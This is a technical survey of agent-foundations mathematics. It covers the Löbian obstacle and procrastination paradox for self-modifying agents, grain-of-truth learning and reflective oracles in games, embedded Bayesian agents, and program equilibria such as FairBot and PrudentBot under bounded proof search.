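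Now suppose the suggestion is to switch to a new program of the same design, with a default that is at least as good. The agent could argue that the new program will take either its default action or one it has proved to be at least as good. But to conclude that the proved action really is at least as good, the agent must assume that what the new program proves is true. If both use the same axioms, the agent can justify this assumption only for statements it can already prove, and it doesn't know in advance which proofs the new program will find. So it can't approve the switch by this argument, even if the new program is an exact copy of itself. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

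Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than carrying on. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the machine can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better, because it can't prove that its own axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, it could prove anything if it carried on, and so might happen to choose the best possible action.

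### Weaker and weaker axioms

An agent can trust a successor that uses weaker axioms. Let T₀ be the standard axioms of set theory, let T₁ add the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same principle for T₁, and so on. An agent using T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent is using T₀ and can't approve another successor this way. Starting with T₁₀₀₀ would only delay this. Each successor can also prove less than the one before, which is odd for an agent trying to improve itself.

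The chain would never end if it had no lowest member. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found an infinite series of consistent systems, each of which proves that everything the next one proves is true. But Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that the systems in any such series have only nonstandard models, so each system, though consistent, implies something false about the ordinary whole numbers.

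Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with an agent that wants to press a button at some point and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits it will face the same choice at the next step. The agent reasons that at the next step it will either press the button or have proved that it will press it later. If it trusts its later proofs, it concludes that it will press the button eventually in either case, so it can safely wait. It reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button.

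This is the procrastination paradox. At each step the agent relies on the next one, so it never has to act. Its false belief that it will press the button can be consistent because nonstandard models of arithmetic contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. In such a model, "the agent presses the button at some step" can be true because the agent presses it at one of these extra steps, which never arrives in reality.

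An agent that uses only the standard axioms of set theory can't justify waiting in this way, so it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle thus prevents the paradox for this agent, and Fallenstein and Soares warn that a solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, constructed an infinite series of systems that prove only truths. System Sₙ consists of Peano arithmetic and the axiom "if n is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in set theory, then Sₙ₊₁ is consistent". If set theory is consistent, no number is the code of such a proof, and Peano arithmetic can check this for any particular n. Sₙ therefore proves that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent. But Peano arithmetic can't prove that this holds for every n, because it can't prove that set theory is consistent, and this keeps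 the series from contradicting Gödel's theorem.

Knowing that a successor's axioms are consistent is enough if the agent's goal is that something should never happen, such as the destruction of the world. Suppose Sₙ₊₁ proves that a program never reaches a certain state, but the program in fact reaches it after a million steps. Peano arithmetic could prove that the program reaches the state by following those steps, so Sₙ₊₁ would be inconsistent. The method doesn't work for the button, because no finite amount of waiting refutes the claim that the agent will eventually press it.

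Fallenstein and Soares extended the method to agents that value later rewards less, so their total reward is finite. The extended method replaces a claim about the total with claims about finite numbers of steps, counting everything after those steps as earning the highest possible reward. These agents can approve an endless series of rewrites. The axioms are contrived, but the result proves that Löb's theorem does not make lasting trust impossible.

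### Credences instead of proofs

Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. A logical inductor, for example, can trust its own later credences without contradiction. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Christiano and his co-authors presented the credences they defined as a possible way for a program to build successors that trust as much mathematics as it does.

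Fallenstein and Soares note that the procrastination paradox arises in almost the same form for these credences. According to *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, it also arises for reflective oracles, which are idealised devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. A participant in that discussion found the paradox hard to take seriously because it requires an infinite future. A deadline does remove it, because the agent has nothing later to rely on at the last step and so presses the button, and at earlier steps it can safely count on doing so. An agent that values later rewards less also has a reason not to wait. But an agent with neither a deadline nor this kind of discounting could still wait forever, even if it used credences instead of proofs.

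The five-and-ten problem also persists when agents use probabilities. An agent that is certain not to take an action can't evaluate it, because doing so would mean dividing by zero. A rule that the agent immediately takes any action with a probability of zero may not solve this. Benson-Tilsen warns that with the credences of Christiano and his co-authors, the rule might only make the probability infinitesimal. In Garrabrant's example, an agent that uses a logical inductor's prices still takes the $5 every day. Such an agent may also refuse to cross the troll's bridge, since a proof that crossing is bad would push its credence in that claim towards 1.

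### Agents with no reason to rewrite themselves

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) took up Armstrong's point and proved results about self-trust for updateless decision theory. They count an agent as trusting its later self if the agent would not prefer to modify that later self.

The proof is almost trivial if the agent chooses a complete plan in advance, covering every observation it might make. Any plan in which the agent rewrites itself leads to the same outward behaviour as some plan in which it doesn't, so rewriting gives no advantage if payoffs depend only on behaviour. But this agent never has to trust its later self, because it has already decided what to do in every case.

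An agent that chooses one response at a time has to rely on its other choices, which are sometimes unreliable. Suppose someone asks it to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and then asks again, telling it that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. Let r be its credence that it presses red the other time, and assume r doesn't depend on what it presses now. Then red is worth 5r and green is worth 10(1 − r), so it presses red if r is above two thirds. Pressing green both times is still the best plan, so the agent would have good reason to rewrite itself.

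Demski and colleagues assume that such failures of coordination don't occur. They then compare rewriting a later response with only pretending to rewrite it:

- Rewriting is worth as much as pretending would be if the later response were already the one the agent wants to install.
- That is worth no more than pretending would be if the later response were the best possible one.
- The agent knows that it will choose the later response by its usual rule, and it expects this to turn out at least as well as the best response it can identify now. So pretending, and leaving the later choice alone, is worth at least as much as rewriting.

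The agent can reach this conclusion without predicting what it will choose later, but it must be able to estimate how good that choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The theorem covers only rewrites that change a single response. An agent that greatly overestimated its later choices would also not want to rewrite itself, so this kind of trust is not evidence that the choices are good.

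Demski and colleagues want to extend the result to agents that use logical induction and so aren't logically omniscient. An updateless agent needs credences about what it might observe, and for an agent that learns by thinking, this includes what it might come to believe. But a sentence listing all of a logical inductor's credences on a given day is far longer than any sentence it has assigned a credence to by then. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified logical induction that gives such long sentences coherent credences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that adding a few more conditions would allow a theorem about self-trust.

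*Tiling Without Omniscience* weakens the assumption about how well the agent can estimate its later choices. A learning agent may expect less from those choices than the best response would yield, as long as the average shortfall approaches zero over time. The proof replaces logical omniscience with a condition on the agent's credences that plays the same role.

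## Agents that learn to predict one another

An agent that must trust a later version of itself is predicting something that reasons as it does, and so is a player whose opponents are also learning. Savage showed that a Bayesian's credence will settle on the true hypothesis if the agent considered that hypothesis from the start. It is harder to ensure that the agent has considered the true hypothesis when it is learning about another learner, because the other's behaviour depends on what it has learned about the agent.

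### How learning can lead to equilibrium

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, values later payoffs less, and sees every past move. A strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each move after any history of moves. Each player starts with credences about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule, and plays a best response to them. It doesn't need to know the other players' payoffs or assume that those players are rational.

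Kalai and Lehrer say that a player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. If this holds for every player, they all learn to predict the course of the game and eventually play something very close to a Nash equilibrium.

The learning part follows from a bound that Meulemans and colleagues use. If a player's credence in the true strategy starts at w, the expected sum of its prediction errors over all rounds is at most log₂(1/w) bits. For example, if the opponent always shows heads, each round in which the player gives heads a probability of one half adds one bit of error. A player whose credence in "always heads" started at 1/1000 can have fewer than ten such rounds in the whole infinite game, since log₂ 1000 is just under 10.

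Accurate predictions don't quite guarantee an equilibrium, because a player can be wrong about what would happen after moves that nobody makes. Suppose two players cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma only because each wrongly believes that the other would punish a single defection forever. Neither defects, so neither discovers the mistake. If we replaced their strategies with ones that would punish defection forever, the players would still make the same moves, and both beliefs would be true. Kalai and Lehrer showed that in repeated games where everybody sees all the moves, there is always a Nash equilibrium that produces the same behaviour, at least approximately.

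*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes a small class of strategies that meets the condition in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy cooperates either forever or until a set round, when it starts defecting for good. If anyone defects earlier, it defects from then on. Suppose a player is sure that the other is using one of these strategies but doesn't know which. After any defection, the best reply is to keep defecting. Before that, the player only has to decide when to start. A player who is almost certain that the other will start in round 100 should start in round 99. Every best reply is therefore in the class, so two such players can both have correct beliefs. But the class works for only one game and leaves out nearly all the strategies an opponent might use.

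### Best replies that fall outside the class

In matching pennies, the first player wins if two coins show the same side and the second wins if they differ. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) considers what happens if each player believes the other is tossing a biased coin. Suppose both start with no opinion about the bias, so that after seeing h heads in n rounds each expects heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2), and both show heads when indifferent.

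| Round | First player's credence that the second will show heads | First player shows | Second player's credence that the first will show heads | Second player shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | heads | 0.50 | heads |
| 2 | 0.67 | heads | 0.67 | tails |
| 3 | 0.50 | heads | 0.75 | tails |
| 4 | 0.40 | tails | 0.80 | tails |
| 5 | 0.33 | tails | 0.67 | tails |
| 6 | 0.29 | tails | 0.57 | tails |

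In rounds 4 to 6, the second player thinks the first is more likely to show heads, but the first is certain to show tails and wins every time. Each player follows a deterministic rule that depends on the history, and the other's beliefs give that rule zero probability. Foster and Young note that the proportion of heads approaches one half under this way of learning, so someone who saw only the long-run totals would think the players had found the Nash equilibrium, even though they had failed to predict each other.

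Adding each player's actual strategy to the other's hypothesis class doesn't fully repair their beliefs, as Meulemans and colleagues explain. Once the second player takes the first player's strategy into account, its own best reply may change to a strategy missing from the first player's class. Adding that strategy may then change the first player's best reply, and so on. The players need a class that already contains the best replies to itself.

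There are uncountably many strategies, and an agent can give positive probability to only countably many of them. The class of all computer programs is countable, but no program can learn to predict every other program's next move in matching pennies. An opponent could run the predicting program and do the opposite of what it predicts, so the prediction would be wrong in every round.

The same problem affects AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI gives some credence to every environment that a program can simulate, favours those with short programs, and plans perfectly. Meulemans and colleagues point out that no program of the kind AIXI considers can simulate AIXI. So if two AIXI agents meet, each is outside the other's hypothesis class, and neither is guaranteed to learn to predict the other.

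### Two impossibility results

The economist John Nachbar proved that in games like matching pennies, no class of strategies can have four desirable properties at once. Wyeth and colleagues list them as follows:

- Each player learns to predict the others.
- Simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping heads and tails, give another strategy in the class.
- For every strategy that randomises, the class has a deterministic one that only makes moves to which the first gives at least some fixed probability.
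- Each player always has a nearly best reply in the class.

To see the conflict, suppose the first player's best reply is a deterministic strategy in the class. By the second property, the class should also contain a strategy for the second player that works out the first player's next move and shows the other side, winning every round. But if the first player learns to predict this strategy, the first player will start matching it, and so can't be using the strategy we assumed.

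Foster and Young's result doesn't depend on any particular class. They change the stakes of matching pennies so that neither player knows exactly what the other wants. If players A and B both show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If A shows heads and B shows tails, A buys B a Coke, and if A shows tails and B shows heads, A buys B a bag of chips. Each player's utilities are drawn at random from a continuous range before the game, and only that player knows them.

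Suppose both players predict each other well. They can't both be certain to show a particular side, because one of them would be losing and would know it. So at least one of them must be randomising, and a rational player randomises only if the two options are worth exactly the same. If B thinks that A will show heads with probability 0.127, B's utilities must satisfy

0.127 × u(buy cone) + 0.873 × u(eat chips) = 0.127 × u(drink coke) + 0.873 × u(buy shake).

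By any given round, only finitely many histories are possible, so B can have made only finitely many different predictions. The probability that randomly drawn utilities exactly satisfy one of the resulting equations is zero, so in every round at least one player predicts badly. This argument assumes that the players ignore the future, but Foster and Young prove a similar result for players who plan ahead, whatever their initial beliefs and way of learning.

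The argument requires players to choose the better option even when the difference is tiny. A player who is almost indifferent would lose almost nothing by randomising, and the other player could then learn the probabilities. So the result seems to count against perfect maximisation more than against learning.

### Reflective oracles

If two players try to predict each other by running each other's programs, neither ever finishes, because each run has to include another run of the program that started it. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a way around this regress, the reflective oracle. It answers questions about programs that may use random numbers and may consult the same oracle. Each question names a program T, an input x and a number p, and asks whether T outputs 1 on x with a probability above p. The answer is

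- "yes" if the probability is above p,
- "no" if it is below p,
- and either of these, possibly at random, if it is exactly p.

If T sometimes runs forever, its probabilities of outputting 1 and 0 add up to less than 1. The oracle then divides the missing probability between the two outputs in some fixed way and answers accordingly.

A program can ask the oracle whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answered "yes", the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. If it always answered "no", the program would always output 1, so that answer would be wrong too. But if the oracle gives each answer half of the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and the definition of the oracle then allows any answer. The oracle can therefore handle this program by randomizing, while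 a predictor that has to give a definite answer would be wrong.

A fixed-point argument shows that reflective oracles exist. Suppose a table assigns each question a probability of answering "yes". This table determines how likely each program is to output 1 when it consults the table. We can then write a corrected table that answers "yes" where the program's probability of outputting 1 is above the question's threshold p, "no" where it is below p, and "yes" with any probability where the two are equal. We need a table that is one of its own corrected tables.

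Every candidate has at least one corrected table, and an average of two corrected tables for the same candidate is also one. If a sequence of candidates converges and their corrected tables converge too, the limit of the corrected tables is a corrected table for the limit of the candidates. This holds because, if a program always stops, a slight change in the table only slightly changes the program's output probabilities. So if the probability is above p for one candidate, it is also above p for all candidates close enough to it, and their corrected tables all have "yes" for that question. Programs that may run forever need a little more care. Christiano and his co-authors used the same three facts for credences that describe themselves, and the same generalisation of Kakutani's theorem completes the proof.

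### Matching pennies with an oracle

Suppose each player in matching pennies is a program that queries the oracle about whether the other player is more likely than not to show heads. The first player shows heads if the answer is "yes" and tails otherwise, and the second does the reverse. Let a and b be the probabilities that the first and second players show heads.

If b were above one half, the first player would always show heads, so the second would always show tails and b would be 0. If b were below one half, the first player would always show tails, so the second would always show heads and b would be 1. So b must be one half, and the same reasoning shows that a is too. The players reach the Nash equilibrium without running each other's programs, and all the randomness in their choices comes from the oracle.

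The oracle's "yes" and "no" answers don't always have to be equally likely. Suppose the first player gets 3 for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails. Heads is then worth 3b and tails 1 − b, so the first player should ask whether b is above one quarter. The only consistent solution is a = 1/2 and b = 1/4, which requires the oracle to answer "yes" to the first player half of the time and to the second player three quarters of the time.

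Wyeth and colleagues extend this method to every computable game. A player can find another program's output probability as precisely as it likes by asking the oracle about p = 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. This lets the player estimate the value of each move. Estimates alone can't show that two moves are exactly tied, so to choose between moves α and β with values V(α) and V(β) between 0 and 1, the player considers a program that outputs 1 with probability

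½ × (V(α) − V(β) + 1)

and asks the oracle whether this is above one half. It chooses α if the answer is "yes" and β if it is "no". In ordinary matching pennies, with α as heads, the formula gives b for the first player, so the question is the same as before. Wyeth and colleagues use this method to prove that every computable game has a Nash equilibrium in which all the players are programs with access to the oracle.

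### A class that contains its own best replies

Kalai and Lehrer's players have to learn each other's strategies, which players in a Nash equilibrium already know. For these players, Wyeth and colleagues use the class of all strategies that a program can follow with access to one particular reflective oracle. This class includes every computable strategy. We can list the whole class by listing all the programs, because the oracle gives even a program that fails to stop a complete set of probabilities. Without the oracle, we would have to work out which programs stop, which no program can do in general.

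A player can spread its credence over the whole list, giving each strategy some positive weight. A program with the oracle can produce both the resulting predictions and a best reply to them. So when all the players are Bayesians with beliefs of this kind, those beliefs contain a grain of truth, and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. In any computable repeated game that the players know, they eventually play nearly as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. In matching pennies, players who care very little about the future end up choosing at random, showing heads about half the time, although a Bayesian never needs to randomise.

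The construction avoids Nachbar's result because it lacks his third property. If the programs are numbered, a strategy can ask the oracle in round t what program t would do, and then do the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is one of the numbered programs, so the new strategy is certain to differ from it in at least one round. Therefore no deterministic strategy can stand in for the new one.

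Foster and Young's result doesn't apply either, because the payoffs can't be arbitrary real numbers. They must be computable, and there are only countably many computable numbers. Wyeth and colleagues argue that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make two options exactly equal in value. Restricting the payoffs this way is reasonable, since no computer could store an arbitrary real number. The oracle therefore produces the indifference that looked like an incredible coincidence in the ice cream game.

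### Games with unknown rules

Players often don't know the rules of the game, or even that anybody else is playing. Learning is then much harder for a Bayesian, who may never try the moves that would correct a mistake. For example, an agent that believes doing anything unusual would lead to disaster never does anything unusual, so it never learns otherwise. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in any environment, however the agents behave, as long as they don't randomise, there are beliefs that make their behaviour a best response and that their experience never contradicts.

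Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, a method dating from 1933. The agent picks one hypothesis at random, with probabilities equal to its current credences. It acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, then picks again. Suppose the agent has credence 0.9 that its usual route is best and 0.1 that a dangerous-looking shortcut is best. A Bayesian might take the usual route forever, but an agent using Thompson sampling takes the shortcut in about one period out of ten until the evidence changes its credences. The agent has to follow each hypothesis for long enough to see the results, so the length of a period depends on how far ahead the agent plans.

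If all the players do this, and their hypotheses include every environment that a program with the oracle can simulate, the probability that any given player is within a small margin of its best response approaches 1. This holds for every computable game, even one that never repeats. But the players no longer maximise expected utility by their own beliefs. They take risks that a strict Bayesian would refuse, and the guarantee depends on those risks.

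### What the solution costs

Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, and so are strategies that use them. As with the credences that Mercier and colleagues constructed for arithmetic, there is no guarantee of how close a computer's current approximation is to the limit. A player that has to move after a minute may act on answers that later turn out to be wrong.

All the players must also use the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues call critical and find hard to justify. Suppose two drivers approach each other, and each asks an oracle whether the other is more likely than not to keep right. Each keeps right if the answer is "yes" and left if it is "no". One reflective oracle can answer "yes" to both drivers, and another can answer "no" to both. The drivers pass safely if both use the first oracle or both use the second, but they crash if each uses a different one. Sharing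 an oracle therefore coordinates them, as a traffic law would. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that members of a common culture might have something like a shared oracle.

They describe their result as a solution to the grain of truth problem. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, disagree. In their example, Alice and Bob play a known game, and each assumes the other's strategy belongs to some class. Alice wants to do nearly as well as if she had known Bob's strategy from the start, whichever strategy in the class he uses. But a strategy that achieves this may lie outside the class, which would make Bob's assumption about Alice false. Kosoy and Pathak think that finding a "general and natural" class that avoids this is still an open problem, despite the progress made with reflective oracles.

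Kosoy and Pathak don't explain what makes a class natural, and they don't dispute the theorem. Wyeth and colleagues have answered the question of whether any broad class can contain its own best replies. But Kosoy and Pathak are looking for learners that run in reasonable time, and by that standard they seem right, since nobody could build a player that uses this class exactly. Their own approach lets a hypothesis describe the world only partly.

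### Agents that predict their own actions

Each player in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem has beliefs about everyone except itself. It treats its own next move as a free choice that provides no evidence about the others. Meulemans and colleagues study embedded Bayesian agents, whose hypotheses, called "universes", describe both how the agent will act and how everything else will respond. When the agent acts, it updates its credences in these universes by Bayes' rule, so its own choices are evidence about which universe it lives in. It chooses by evidential decision theory, taking the action it would most like to learn it had taken.

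Suppose two of these agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, with the usual payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 if only one defects. They care only about the current round, so they have no reason to build a reputation or fear retaliation. Each has a credence c that the other is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise takes the other to be an unrelated player who will cooperate with probability r. If the agent cooperates, it expects the other to cooperate with probability c + (1 − c)r. If it defects, that probability is only (1 − c)r. The two options are worth

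- cooperate: 2c + 2(1 − c)r
- defect: 1 + 2(1 − c)r

so the agent cooperates if c is above one half.

In an example of this kind from Meulemans and colleagues, the agents are identical but don't know it. Suppose c starts at 0.2, so both defect at first. An unrelated player might have moved differently, so every round in which the agents make the same move is evidence that they are copies. The second column gives illustrative probabilities that an unrelated player would have defected in every round so far.

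| Round | Probability that an unrelated player would have matched every move so far | Credence that the other is a copy | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | defect |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.33 | defect |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.45 | defect |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.56 | cooperate |

From the fourth round on, both cooperate and become increasingly confident that they are copies. But if each had initially believed that 30% of unrelated players always defect, the probability in the second column could never fall below 0.3. Their credence that they are copies would then never rise above 0.45, and they would defect forever. Whether they cooperate therefore depends on their initial credences.

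Meulemans and colleagues argue that those credences should favour copies, because a universe with two identical agents can be described in about half the length needed for one with two different agents of similar complexity. This is a good reason to think a copy more likely than any particular stranger. But there are many possible strangers, so the argument doesn't determine how large the total credence in a copy should be.

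### Embedded equilibria

Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so Meulemans and colleagues define two other kinds of equilibrium for embedded agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent correctly predicts what happens, and its strategy is best according to its beliefs. An embedded equilibrium also requires the agents to agree on what would follow if one of them did something it never does.

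Such agreement is necessary because an agent that is certain to cooperate would have to divide by zero to evaluate defecting. Meulemans and colleagues mix a small amount of some other distribution into the agent's beliefs and then let that amount shrink to zero. For example, suppose the agents either both cooperate, with probability 1 − ε, or both defect, with probability ε. However small ε is, an agent that defects should be certain that the other defects too, so defecting is worth 1 and cooperating is worth 2.

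The result depends on which outcome receives the small probability ε. If it had gone to one agent defecting while the other cooperated, defecting would have been worth 3, and cooperation would not have been an equilibrium. The definition of an embedded equilibrium makes the agents' assumptions explicit but doesn't determine which are right. That information has to come from elsewhere, for instance from the knowledge that both agents run the same program.

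Meulemans and colleagues prove a counterpart of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. In a repeated game, if each agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth and give every possible history positive probability, the agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium. If they also all start with the same beliefs, their behaviour approaches that of an embedded equilibrium. And if they treat their own strategies as unrelated to everyone else's, they behave like ordinary Bayesian players and approach a Nash equilibrium. To satisfy the grain of truth condition with a broad class of universes, Meulemans and colleagues use either a reflective oracle or a new predictor that can handle universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor.

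An ordinary Bayesian player can behave like the cooperating agents if its hypotheses are broad enough. Suppose it starts with a credence of 0.2 that the world copies whatever move it makes. Its credences then change exactly as in the table, and it starts cooperating in the same round. But unlike the embedded agent, it cooperates because it falsely believes that its move causes the other player's.

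An agent that predicts its own actions can also do less planning. It can look one step ahead and use its predictions of its own later behaviour to judge what would follow, instead of working out the best move for every future situation. Its actions then improve on its predictions by one step of planning. As the agent learns this, its predictions come to include that step, so looking one step beyond them amounts to looking two steps ahead, then three, and so on. The proof that this approaches perfect planning needs an extra condition, roughly that an unusual move never leaves the agent much worse at predicting how well it could do. Meulemans and colleagues show that the condition fails for beliefs that spread credence over all programs and favour short ones. An agent that plans further and further ahead as time passes doesn't need the condition, but it has to do the planning that the shortcut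 avoids.

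## Programs that read each other's source code

Players who see only each other's moves may need many rounds to learn how the others behave. Programs can avoid this if each can read the other's source code before acting. In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's code as input and outputs a move, and the players get the usual payoffs for those moves. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) assumes that every program stops, or else counts a program that runs forever as defecting. It also lets each program read its own code, but only for convenience, because a programmer can write a program that reproduces its own code.

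The examples below use a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

### Cooperating with exact copies

A program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read, as Tennenholtz (2004) noted in *Program Equilibrium*. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. The two copies cooperate, so each player gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the remaining copy defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. The two copies are therefore a Nash equilibrium of the program game, which Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium.

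*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot and traces it to two writers of the 1980s. In the same decade, Binmore also imagined players exchanging their code, though he considered cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational.

Programs like CliqueBot can support many other outcomes. Tennenholtz proved a general theorem, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates. Average payoffs are possible in a program equilibrium if and only if the players could reach them by randomising independently and each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could hold that player to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that lowest payoff is 1. For example, Alice's program could cooperate 60% of the time and Bob's all the time, with each defecting if the other's code differs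 from the code specified for this equilibrium. Alice then gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 on average and Bob gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Any other program would get Bob at most 1, because Alice's program would defect against it.

CliqueBot defects even against a copy of itself with an extra space or comment, or the same program in another programming language. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A looser test of the text is easy to fool. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Caspar Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which programs searched each other's code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

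### Cooperating because of a proof

Barasz and colleagues studied FairBot, a program that tests what its opponent does rather than how the opponent's code looks. FairBot searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because the proof that it cooperates is easy to find, and defects against one that always defects, because no such proof exists. Two FairBots also cooperate with each other, because both proof searches succeed, even though each program seems to be waiting for a proof about the other. Vladimir Slepnev first showed this using Löb's theorem, by which Peano arithmetic proves a statement whenever it proves that the statement is true if provable.

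Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates".

1. The first FairBot cooperates if there is a proof of B, and the second cooperates if there is a proof of A. Peano arithmetic can prove both facts from the code.
2. Suppose "A and B" is provable. Then A is provable and so is B.
3. By step 1, both programs cooperate, so "A and B" is true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 are themselves a proof in Peano arithmetic that if "A and B" is provable, it is true.
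5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "A and B".
6. Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate.

The argument works even if the two programs have different code. They can be written in different languages and even use different axioms, as long as both sets are strong enough to prove these steps.

If Peano arithmetic proves only truths, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates, because FairBot cooperates only after finding a proof that the opponent will cooperate. FairBot's opponent therefore never gets 3. Another FairBot gets 2, the next-highest payoff, so no program does better against FairBot, and two FairBots form a program equilibrium.

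The same reasoning can also lead to a bad outcome. FairBot's mirror image defects if it can prove that the opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. Its default is friendlier than FairBot's, but two copies defect against each other. The proof is the one above with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled what happens when FairBot meets its mirror image, provided both search for proofs up to the same length. Their proof system treats the two moves symmetrically, so swapping the names of the moves turns any proof into another proof of the same length. Either both searches therefore succeed or both fail, and in either case the programs make opposite moves. Since no program can exploit FairBot, FairBot must defect and the mirror image must cooperate. FairBot exploits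 its mirror image because it can't find a short enough proof that the mirror image will cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues consider it a flaw that FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, since FairBot could get 3 by defecting. Before cooperating, their PrudentBot also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate.

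For this second check, PrudentBot needs an extra axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against a constant defector because it finds no proof that the defector cooperates. Proving that FairBot will find no such proof requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic can't prove about itself.

### Searching only short proofs

If no proof exists, FairBot never stops searching. To make the program practical to run, let FairBot(k) search only proofs of at most k symbols. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two copies do when they play each other and k is very large. All of them, like Critch himself, first gave a wrong answer or a bad argument. Most expected both searches to reach the limit and fail. Critch argued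 in a 2019 journal article that both succeed.

Let □ₖφ be the statement that φ has a proof of at most k symbols, and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. The bounded theorem says, in its simplest form, that

if ⊢ for all k, □ₖp(k) → p(k), then for some number K, ⊢ for all k > K, p(k).

For FairBot, p(k) is the statement "FairBot(k) cooperates with its copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot(k) finds it and cooperates, so the theorem's condition holds. The copies therefore cooperate whenever k is above K.

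The proof fits within the limit because it is a general argument that covers all large k at once, rather than following the search step by step. This argument has a fixed length. Applying it to a particular k only requires writing down that number, and even 10^100 has just 333 binary digits. As k grows, the limit soon exceeds the length of the proof.

Critch extended the result to pairs of different programs with different limits on proof length. Each program must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and must search longer proofs when the other's code is longer. Two such programs cooperate if both limits are high enough.

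These results depend on how efficiently a proof system can describe its own proofs. If a statement has a proof of k symbols, the system must be able to prove that fact without using too many more symbols. Critch thought it reasonable to expect the length of this second proof to be roughly proportional to k. His argument also uses, inside the proof system, the fact that some functions of k eventually outgrow others. This step is valid only if the system can prove these comparisons, which doesn't follow from their being true. This seems to be the condition that Levine calls "internal domination" and lists as still to be established for a specific system.

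Two months after Levine's survey, Duclaux and colleagues published a version of the bounded theorem, and of FairBot's cooperation with itself, for one fully specified system. A computer checked every step. In their system, the resources needed to describe a proof grow at most as a polynomial of degree 16 in the proof's length. That bound is enough because the argument only has to describe proofs whose length grows roughly as a power of log k.

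However, they did not calculate K, which could be enormous under a bound of this kind. For example, k stays above (log₂ k)¹⁶ only once k exceeds about 3 × 10³². The true threshold may be far lower. Levine poses an open problem about how long the shortest proof of a statement might have to be, given a proof of k symbols that the statement is true if provable. He suggests starting with two specific programs in a weak proof system and finding the smallest limit at which they cooperate. Without such numbers, we know that two FairBots cooperate if their limits are high enough, but we don't know whether any computer could finish the search.

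A limit on proof length causes more trouble for PrudentBot, because its second check may then require a short proof that another search of the same length fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that if two such PrudentBots cooperate, their proof system can prove in about n symbols that it has no proof of a contradiction up to about n symbols long. Nobody knows whether such a short proof exists. If it doesn't, bounded PrudentBots defect against each other and against FairBot.

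### Running the other program

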